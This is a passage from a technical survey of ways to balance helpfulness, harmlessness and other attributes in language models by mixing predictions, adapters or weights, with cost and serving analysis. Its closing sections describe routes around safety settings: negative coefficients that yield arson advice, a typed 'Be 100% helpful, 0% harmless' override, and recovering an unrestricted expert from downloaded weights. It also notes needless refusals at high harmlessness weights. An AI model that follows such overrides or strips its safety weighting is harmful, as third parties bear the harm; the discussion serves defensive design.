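For "spray", the equal mixture is √(0.60 × 0.10) ≈ 0.245. "Call" gets 0.300 and the third token gets 0.245. Dividing each value by the total of 0.790 gives the probabilities in the table. "Call" ends up with the highest probability, although neither expert ranks it first, because neither gives it a low probability. A simple average of the probabilities would rank it last.

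Adding logarithms also lets a single expert make a word very unlikely by giving it a very low probability. If the harmlessness expert gave "spray" a probability of only 0.001 and shifted the rest to "wait", the equal mixture would give "spray" about 0.04, while the simple average would give it 0.30.

### Whole responses and single tokens

The formula is exact for whole responses but not for single tokens, because the value of a token depends on what comes after it. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, write the optimal choice of token a after text s as

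π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/β),

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β).

Q(s, a) is the token's reward plus V, the value of the text including that token. V is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, so V for a weighted sum of rewards generally differs from the weighted sum of the V for each reward. Each expert in effect assigns probabilities as if it will also write the rest of the response.

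For example, suppose β is 1 and the reference model chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability. After A, two endings are equally likely, with helpfulness and harmlessness rewards of (4, 0) and (0, 4). After B there is one ending, with rewards of (3, 3). Each expert gives A a probability of 0.58, because it would usually continue to the ending that suits its attribute. An equal mixture of the experts therefore also gives A 0.58. But when the rewards are weighted equally, both endings after A have a combined reward of 2 and the ending after B has 3, so the optimal policy chooses A with a probability of only 0.27.

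Mixing the probabilities of whole responses handles this correctly. Each ending after A has a very low probability under one of the experts, which lowers the combined probability of responses that start with A. Token-by-token mixing rescales the probabilities to sum to one at every step, so the experts' disagreement about the endings doesn't make A less likely.

### Multi-Objective Decoding

In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the formula into a method called Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD). MOD runs all the experts on the same text and picks the token with the highest weighted sum of log-probabilities. They acknowledge that working token by token may degrade the result.

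With Llama-2-7B experts trained by PPO, MOD generally achieved better trade-offs between attributes on Reddit summaries than both rewarded soups and scalarised training. On assistant conversations, it beat rewarded soups for every pair of attributes. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its overall reward was 12.8 per cent higher than that of rewarded soups. Scalarised training balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD did.

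These results fit the earlier finding that averaging parameters approximates averaging predictions with less compute. Shi and colleagues also prove that, for policies trained with a KL penalty, the best compromise is not always a weighted average of the experts' parameters.

MOD can combine models of different sizes, which weight averaging cannot do. In one experiment, MOD combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one on general feedback.

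| Model or mixture | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| General feedback model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Equal mixture | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| 75% coding, 10% safety, 15% general | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

The last mixture improves on the coding model in every column. The equal mixture is better at reasoning than any of the three models but worse at coding than all of them. The coding model had only supervised training, so the derivation above does not strictly apply, and a developer has to test each mixture.

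The coefficients can also be negative, which reverses an attribute. When Shi and colleagues changed the coefficients for helpfulness and harmlessness from (1, 0) to (5, −4), the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the model gave enthusiastic advice on arson. Rewarded soups with the same coefficients only repeated a single word. A harmlessness expert can therefore make a model more harmful if users can choose any coefficient.

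### Guiding a frozen model with small reward models

MOD requires a trained policy for each attribute, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. A developer could instead leave the large model unchanged and steer it with reward models. But ordinary reward models score complete responses, so their scores for unfinished text are often inaccurate, and completing the response for every candidate token is slow.

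*GenARM* (2024) addresses this with autoregressive reward models. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, describe these as language models whose log-probabilities serve as rewards for single tokens. The developer trains one for each attribute on preference pairs, so that the preferred response gets the higher total. During generation, the probability of the next token is proportional to

π_base × π₁^(w₁/β) × … × πₙ^(wₙ/β),

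where π_base is the frozen model and the other factors are the reward models. In contrast to MOD, the base model stays in the formula, and the reward models can be much smaller than it is.

Lin and colleagues see two problems with this method. Separately trained reward models may conflict when combined, and each one adds computation. Their method, PARM, trains a single reward model that takes the preference weights as input. Its parameters are

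θ(w) = θ₀ + s[B₁W₁A₁ + B₂W₂(w)A₂].

This is a LoRA adapter with a small square matrix between its two factors. The first term is the same for all users. In the second term, a linear layer computes the small matrix, W₂, from the user's preference weights. W₂ was only 4 × 4 in the experiments, so a few numbers per layer represent the user's preferences. Panacea's adapter is a special case in which the small matrices are diagonal. Each training step draws random preference weights and applies them to the losses for the separate attributes.

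The table shows results on helpfulness and harmlessness for two frozen Alpaca models. All the trained parts came from the 7B version. The mean inner product is the average reward, weighted by the user's preferences.

| Frozen model | Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Rewarded soups | 69.8 | 1.40 |
| | MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 |
| | GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| | PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 |
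| 65B | MOD, with 7B experts as guides | 96.6 | 2.94 |
| | GenARM | 114.8 | 1.81 |
| | PARM | 121.7 | 3.46 |

Rewarded soups and MOD replace the 7B model with trained experts, so they have no frozen model in the first group. GenARM had a higher hypervolume than MOD but a much lower weighted reward. GenARM's settings clustered in parts of the front, so users often did not get the balance they asked for.

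PARM's advantage over GenARM seems to come mostly from its adapter design. When Lin and colleagues used Panacea's adapter in their single reward model instead, hypervolume was 101.8, barely above GenARM's. PARM also trained for two passes through the data and GenARM for one, which may explain some of the difference.

In a test on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, reward models with 1.1 billion parameters guided Llama-2-7B-Chat. PARM reached a hypervolume of 82.1, compared with 44.4 for GenARM and 42.9 for the MOD variant. All three methods trained for the same number of passes through the data here, so extra training can't explain PARM's larger lead.

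*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate matrices for each attribute. Its reward model computes one set of shared features, then scales and shifts them according to a weighted mixture of the attributes' text descriptions. On helpfulness and harmlessness, hypervolume rose by 18.5 per cent and the mean inner product by 30.2 per cent.

### Learning the coefficients from a user's choices

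The methods so far assume that users can state their preference weights. Spectral Souping, the method of Chow and colleagues, infers mixing coefficients from comparisons. The developer first trains one policy for each attribute or type of preference. For a new user, the method then combines their logits, the unnormalised log-probabilities that a model computes for each token:

(1 − Σλₖ) × logits of the starting model + Σλₖ × logits of policy k.

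The coefficients λₖ can be negative and do not have to sum to one. To find them, the user chooses between pairs of responses. For each pair, the method computes how strongly every trained policy favours the chosen response, relative to the starting model:

dₖ = β log[πₖ(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[πₖ(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)].

It then models the probability of the user's choice as σ(λ₁d₁ + … + λ_Kd_K). This is logistic regression with one input for each policy, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. Fitting the weights λ₁, …, λ_K leaves the language models unchanged.

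Suppose there are two policies, both coefficients start at 0.5, and a pair has d = (2, −1). The predicted probability of the user's choice is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.38 × d to the coefficients, which changes them to about (0.88, 0.31) and raises this probability to 0.81. Further comparisons adjust the coefficients in the same way.

The theory behind the method rests on two assumptions:

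- The reward for every token is a linear function of the starting model's internal features.
- The text that follows depends only on a fixed number of recent tokens.

Under these assumptions, Q is also linear in the features for every reward. If the trained policies cover enough directions in this feature space, some mixture matches the user's ideal policy at every token. The method can avoid the problem with single tokens because it fits the coefficients instead of copying them from the preference weights.

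The theorem does not guarantee performance "arbitrarily close" to that of a policy trained for the user, although the paper's introduction describes such performance. The bound does not go to zero even when the policies cover the whole feature space, so the theorem cannot rule out a remaining loss. The bound also includes a term for the mismatch between the user's true weights and the relative sizes of the coefficients, and a penalty for negative coefficients. In addition, the theorem covers only changes to the output layer, whereas the experiments used adapters in all the intermediate layers.

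Chow and colleagues tested the method with Gemma 3 models on three tasks, each with five new users. They compared it with separate reinforcement learning for each user, which they treated as a practical upper limit. The last column shows the number of policies below which performance dropped significantly.

| Task | Policies trained | Share of user-specific performance | Drop below |
|---|---|---|---|
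| UltraFeedback answers | 30 | 83% | 7 |
| Prompts for image generation | 32 | 88% | 5 |
| Sleep coaching | 15 | 72% | 13 |

The method needed about seven policies on UltraFeedback, which rates four attributes, so one policy per attribute may not be enough. In sleep coaching, where the policies represented levels of five personality traits, it needed nearly all of them. The researchers removed policies at random, and with careful selection the method might have needed fewer.

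Spectral Souping also outperformed Personalized Soups, which averages adapter parameters, even after the researchers tuned that method's coefficients. All the users were simulated, by reward models in the first task and by other models in the rest. Real people may be less consistent and may not be willing to compare many pairs.

### PRISM: training policies to be mixed

The experts in MOD and Spectral Souping never generate text together during training. PRISM, from Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, changes this. It trains one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy that learns what bad responses look like. During both training and use, it combines their logits as

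z = α₁z₁ + … + αₙzₙ − γz₋, with α₁ + … + αₙ − γ = 1.

The negative policy learns from responses that fail on at least one reward. For each response, the method converts every advantage to a number between 0 and 1 and takes their geometric mean. The geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3, while their ordinary mean is 0.5, so one serious failure marks the response as bad.

All the policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. Training each positive policy on its own reward updates both its prefix and the shared model, while training the negative policy updates only its prefix. The title is not quite accurate, because several rewards change the shared parameters.

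The table shows how often answers to science questions were both correct and in the required format. It compares PRISM with the best of three methods that combine rewards (GDPO and two versions of GRPO).

| Model | ScienceQA, best other method | ScienceQA, PRISM | GPQA, best other method | GPQA, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 58.0% | 68.5% | 9.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.3% | 76.5% | 21.4% | 25.7% |
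| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.0% | 84.1% | 27.5% | 28.6% |

The large gain on DeepSeek comes mainly from formatting. On GPQA, PRISM used the right format in 81 per cent of answers, compared with at most 28 per cent for the other methods, while accuracy rose only from 30.8 to 33.0 per cent. One of the paper's main results seems to contain an arithmetic error. The paper reports an overall score of 71.3 for the smaller Qwen model, 8 points ahead of GDPO, but averaging the component scores in the usual way gives 65.9, a lead of less than 3 points.

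PRISM scored slightly higher than the other methods on both helpfulness and harmlessness in all three test sets. On Alpaca prompts, it scored 3.17 and 3.65, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for the best other method. In tool use, its accuracy was 53.5 per cent on the benchmark's own measure. This fell to 52.5 per cent when each policy generated its training responses alone, so training on mixed responses seems to help a little.

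Liang and colleagues tested control with three sets of weights, and each measure was highest when the policy for that measure had the most weight. Results were less favourable when Karouzos and Aletras independently tested PRISM in their own training setup. Its hypervolume was lower than LambdaMix's on all four models, both for helpfulness with harmlessness and for mathematics with instructions. On Qwen3.5-9B, its range of control was also no wider than that of CLP's prompt variant.

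### The price of mixing during generation

Unlike merging, combining predictions makes generation more expensive with each additional model:

| Method | What runs for every token, with n attributes |
|---|---|
| MOD | n experts |
| GenARM | The base model and n reward models |
| PARM | The base model and one reward model |
| Spectral Souping | The starting model and all the trained policies |
| PRISM | One model with n + 1 different prefixes |

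Spectral Souping with 30 policies would need 31 forward passes per token. Its second version instead draws a token from the starting model and accepts or rejects it according to the mixture. This version performed almost as well, but it becomes slow when the user's preferences differ greatly from the starting model's behaviour, because it then rejects most tokens.

Generation time may not change in proportion to the number of models or prefixes. PRISM processes all its prefixes in one batch, so the delay per token is that of a single pass, although memory and computation still grow with n + 1. Lin and colleagues say that PARM makes inference n times faster than GenARM. But both methods have to run the frozen 7B model, and with three attributes, generating 512 tokens took 39.0 seconds with PARM, compared with 48.4 seconds with GenARM.

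All these methods also require the models to share a vocabulary, because they add the models' values for each token. If one model stores "exterminator" as a single token and another splits it in two, their lists of probabilities do not cover the same tokens.

Methods that call reward models during generation also need compute for scoring. *Sample Reward Soups* (2026) reduces this compute for image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. At each step, the method scores 30 slightly different versions of the unfinished image to estimate which direction increases the reward. Developers who want images for many balances would normally repeat this scoring for each balance. *Sample Reward Soups* instead estimates one direction per reward and interpolates between them. This works early on, when images for different balances are still similar. After 20 of the 50 steps,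 the method returns to scoring each balance directly. It reached a similar hypervolume with 1.8 to 2.7 times fewer reward queries.

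## What each integration point costs, and who sets the balance

Combining predictions makes every response more expensive to generate. At the other integration points, most of the cost comes from training and depends above all on the number of runs. If preference weights move in steps of 1/k, the number of possible balances between n attributes is

(k + n − 1)! / [k! (n − 1)!].

With steps of 0.1, k is 10, so two attributes give 11 balances and four give 286. For four attributes, scalarised training needs one run per balance, or 286 runs. Rewarded soups trains one expert per attribute, which takes 4 runs, and a conditioned policy needs a single run. Halving the steps to 0.05 raises the number of scalarised training runs to 1,771 and leaves the other two unchanged.

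### Measured training costs

Lee and colleagues measured training time for harmlessness and helpfulness on an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory.

| Method | What they trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scalarised training | Eleven policies | 101.94 |
| Rewarded soups | Two experts | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | Two experts on mixed rewards | At least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | One policy, with extra stages or passes | 20.12 |
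| Panacea | One policy, with extra stages or passes | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | One policy, in one pass | 8.95 |

Each scalarised policy and each expert for rewarded soups took about 9.3 hours, so the gap between the two methods comes entirely from the number of runs. At that rate, 286 policies would take about 2,650 GPU hours and four experts about 37.

The methods' relative training times also depend on the implementation. Rewards-in-Context took about half as long as training one scalarised policy in its original experiments, but more than twice as long here.

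Karouzos and Aletras counted runs, completions (responses the model generates during training) and stored adapter parameters for Qwen3.5-9B. Each run used 32,000 completions, 64 for each of its 500 updates.

| Method | Runs | Completions | Stored parameters | Balances available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Prompt conditioning | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
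| Merging two experts | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | Any |
| Specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

These counts don't translate directly into hours. For example, LambdaMix can run two adapters for every token, while a specialist runs one. The storage differences hardly matter because, at 16 bits per number, the five specialists' adapters take up about 66 MB, compared with about 18 GB for the base model they share.

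### Why the two studies disagree

The first study favours a policy that reads its weights from the prompt, and the second favours adapter mixtures. We cannot rank the two methods against each other, because neither study tested the other's method and most other conditions also differed.

| | MAESTRO study | LambdaMix study |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Llama-2-7B | Olmo 3 7B and three Qwen models |
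| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO with standardised rewards |
| Adapter rank | 64 | 8 |
| Longest response | 128 tokens | 512 or 1,024 tokens |
| Harmlessness scorer | GPT-2 large | A 7-billion-parameter model |
| Tasks | Assistant conversations, summaries | Assistant conversations, mathematics with instructions, rewriting |

The prompt for the second study's prompt-conditioned baseline also gave the model less guidance than MAESTRO's. Karouzos and Aletras put the weights after the user's request, next to unexplained labels such as "pku_helpfulness". MAESTRO's prompt explains each attribute, which helped MAESTRO reach the extremes.

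Training length also differed. With eight completions per prompt, 500 updates cover only 4,000 prompts, about a tenth of the helpfulness and harmlessness data, while MAESTRO made a full pass through about 30,000 prompts. A short run may particularly hurt prompt conditioning, because the policy has to learn what the weights stated in the prompt mean, whereas an adapter mixture changes the parameters directly.

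Which method works better also depends on the task. In the study by Karouzos and Aletras, prompt conditioning had a higher hypervolume than plain averaging of a helpfulness adapter and a harmlessness adapter on all three Qwen models. In mathematics, averaging scored higher on all four models, with 0.7964 against 0.5722 for prompt conditioning on the largest.

In both studies, the favoured method learned from preference weights that varied within a single run, and it mostly beat averages of separately trained experts. Choosing between MAESTRO and LambdaMix would require training both on the same base model, with the same rewards and number of completions.

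### Adding and removing attributes

With rewarded soups, adding an attribute requires training one more expert, which would take about 9.3 GPU hours at the rate above. Training MAESTRO from scratch took 8.95 GPU hours. Reusing old experts therefore saves little compute, unless a conditioned policy needs a much longer run for each extra attribute. Lee and colleagues timed MAESTRO with only two attributes.

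Rame and colleagues point out that separate training runs need no communication between servers, so different organisations could train experts on data they keep private. In their captioning experiments, each added expert widened the range of rewards on which the averaged model could perform well.

Adding a new attribute requires complete retraining with fixed rewards, Bone Soups and probably LambdaMix. Multi-Objective Decoding needs only one new expert, but that expert then has to run for every token.

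With rewarded soups, an attribute is easy to remove if its reward model turns out to be faulty, because leaving its expert out of the average also leaves out everything that expert learned. In a conditioned policy or a set of jointly trained adapters, setting the attribute's weight to zero may not remove its influence, because its reward also shaped parameters shared with the other attributes.

### Serving many balances

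A developer can merge an adapter into the base model or keep it separate. Kliukovkin (2026) explains in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* that a merged adapter adds no work per token, but each merged version needs a full copy of the model. For an 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers, storing a merged copy for each of 286 balances would take about 4.6 terabytes. In Kliukovkin's survey of 7,051 public adapters, the median file size for base models of this size was 160 MiB. Four such adapters take 640 MiB, and the server can mix them into any of the 286 balances.

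Merged copies also waste computing time. GPUs work most efficiently on batches of requests, and *CaraServe* (2024) notes that separate copies miss opportunities for batching. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) showed that requests for different adapters could share one base model and one batch. Their system had 12 times the throughput of existing ones and added 2 milliseconds per token. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) changes the mixture for each request by adjusting only the adapters' scaling factors, since recomputing merged matrices every time would add significant overhead.

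Separate adapters slow generation by more than their size suggests. For the square matrix in the first section, a rank-64 adapter adds about 3 per cent to the arithmetic. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) measured the delay when Qwen3-8B served one request at a time. One rank-64 adapter added 16 per cent with a 16-bit base model, 26 per cent with an 8-bit one and 43 per cent with a 4-bit one. The GPU computes the adapter in small separate steps, which take just as long when the base model runs faster.

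Tran and Yu overlap these steps with the base model's own computation. On an H100 GPU, this cut the adapter's time per layer from 53 to 12 microseconds. With 32 adapters in use, throughput rose by only 5 to 9 per cent on seven of nine combinations of GPU and model.

Merging avoids the delay, but it can erase small updates if the base model's weights are already rounded to 8 or 4 bits. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart. An update of 0.06 moves a weight to the next value, but at half strength the update is only 0.03, and rounding removes it. An attribute with a small mixing coefficient could therefore lose much of its influence in the merged model.

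Published speed-ups are a poor guide to which serving system is fastest. Kliukovkin found 27 papers that compare their system with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, but the papers set up vLLM in at least five different ways. The reported gains range from a few per cent to 57.9 times. The median main test used 20 adapters, more than enough for one adapter per attribute but far fewer than 286 ready-made mixtures. According to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), mixing adapters of different ranks can severely reduce performance, which is a reason to give every attribute's adapter the same rank.

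Prompt conditioning is simpler to serve, because requests with different weights use the same parameters and can share a batch, whereas the program llama.cpp does not batch requests with different adapter settings. With either approach, changing the balance mid-conversation generally means recomputing the intermediate results that servers save for text they have already processed. Kliukovkin notes that results computed with one adapter are generally invalid with another. MAESTRO's weights come at the start of the prompt, so changing them affects the results for everything after them.

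### Testing the balances on offer

Karouzos and Aletras advise developers to test the available settings for harmful outputs before deployment and to restrict those settings where necessary. Their helpfulness and harmlessness test has 1,354 prompts, so testing a policy with one fixed balance takes 1,354 responses, testing eleven balances takes 14,894, and testing 286 takes 387,244.

Testing only the extreme settings would take less work, but the settings between them can be worse. On Qwen3-4B, LambdaMix's average harmlessness fell in three of the ten steps that increased the weight on harmlessness. The even split also gave the least harmless answer to the earlier question about manipulative marketing. A developer could offer a few tested presets instead of a continuous slider, but this would give less precise control.

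### Who decides

With a fixed reward, the developer chooses the balance for everyone before knowing what users want. The result also depends heavily on the preferences of the annotators, who are often a small group based mainly in the United States. Rame and colleagues borrow the phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" for this problem. Adjustable weights could serve under-represented groups better and could adapt to a user's changing preferences without another training run.

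This case is strongest for attributes such as humour and brevity, which mainly affect the person who chooses them. Harmlessness also protects other people, so a user who sets its weight to zero may get instructions for hurting someone who had no say in the choice. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge this risk in their own method, and Rame and colleagues favour personalisation within bounds. A sensible division would let users set style freely while the developer limits how far they can lower the weight on harmlessness.

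An upper limit could be useful too, because high harmlessness weights can lead to needless refusals, like the one about yogurt.

A minimum weight does not guarantee a minimum level of safety. In the wasp-nest example, if the developer requires a weight of at least 0.3 for harmlessness, a user who chooses 0.4 for harmlessness and 0.6 for helpfulness still gets the riskier answer A, which totals 0.70 against 0.60 for B. Setting the limit by results would be safer, for instance by allowing only balances at which the model rarely complies with dangerous requests. A minimum weight still makes testing easier because it reduces the number of balances to test. With four attributes and steps of 0.1, requiring at least 0.3 for harmlessness leaves 120 of the 286 balances.

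### How to enforce a limit

With a fixed reward, the developer can build the limit into training, for example by giving the helpfulness reward only to responses that pass a safety check, much as Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers. A weighted sum is not enough, because a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a loss in harmlessness. Once the limit is trained in, users have no setting to lower, although they can still try to get around the training with clever prompts.

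With a conditioned policy, the server can write the weights into the prompt and raise any harmlessness weight that is too low. But users could type "Be 100% helpful, 0% harmless" in their own messages, and the policy has learned to act on such text. Lee and colleagues mention earlier work that states the weights with special tokens, which a server could block users from entering.

The developer can also leave low harmlessness weights out of training. If u is a random number between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.3 + 0.7u never falls below 0.3, so training never rewards the policy for ignoring harm. The policy might still extrapolate when a prompt states a lower weight, so the developer also needs to test such prompts.

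When the server combines predictions or mixes adapters, it can check the coefficients for every request. It should reject negative coefficients, which can reverse an attribute. It could also require more weight on harmlessness for risky prompts than for safe ones.

With merged policies, the developer can set the bounds by choosing the experts, as Rame and colleagues suggest, but still has to test the mixtures. The developer could, for example, replace the pure helpfulness expert with a tested mixture, θ_mix = 0.7θ_help + 0.3θ_harmless, and let users average only this model and the harmlessness expert. The harmlessness expert's share then never falls below 30 per cent.

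This works only while the developer keeps the parameters private. Anyone who can download both models can recover the helpfulness expert exactly:

θ_help = (θ_mix − 0.3θ_harmless) / 0.7.

Limits on adapter coefficients have the same weakness, because a user with the files can choose any coefficient or train the model further.
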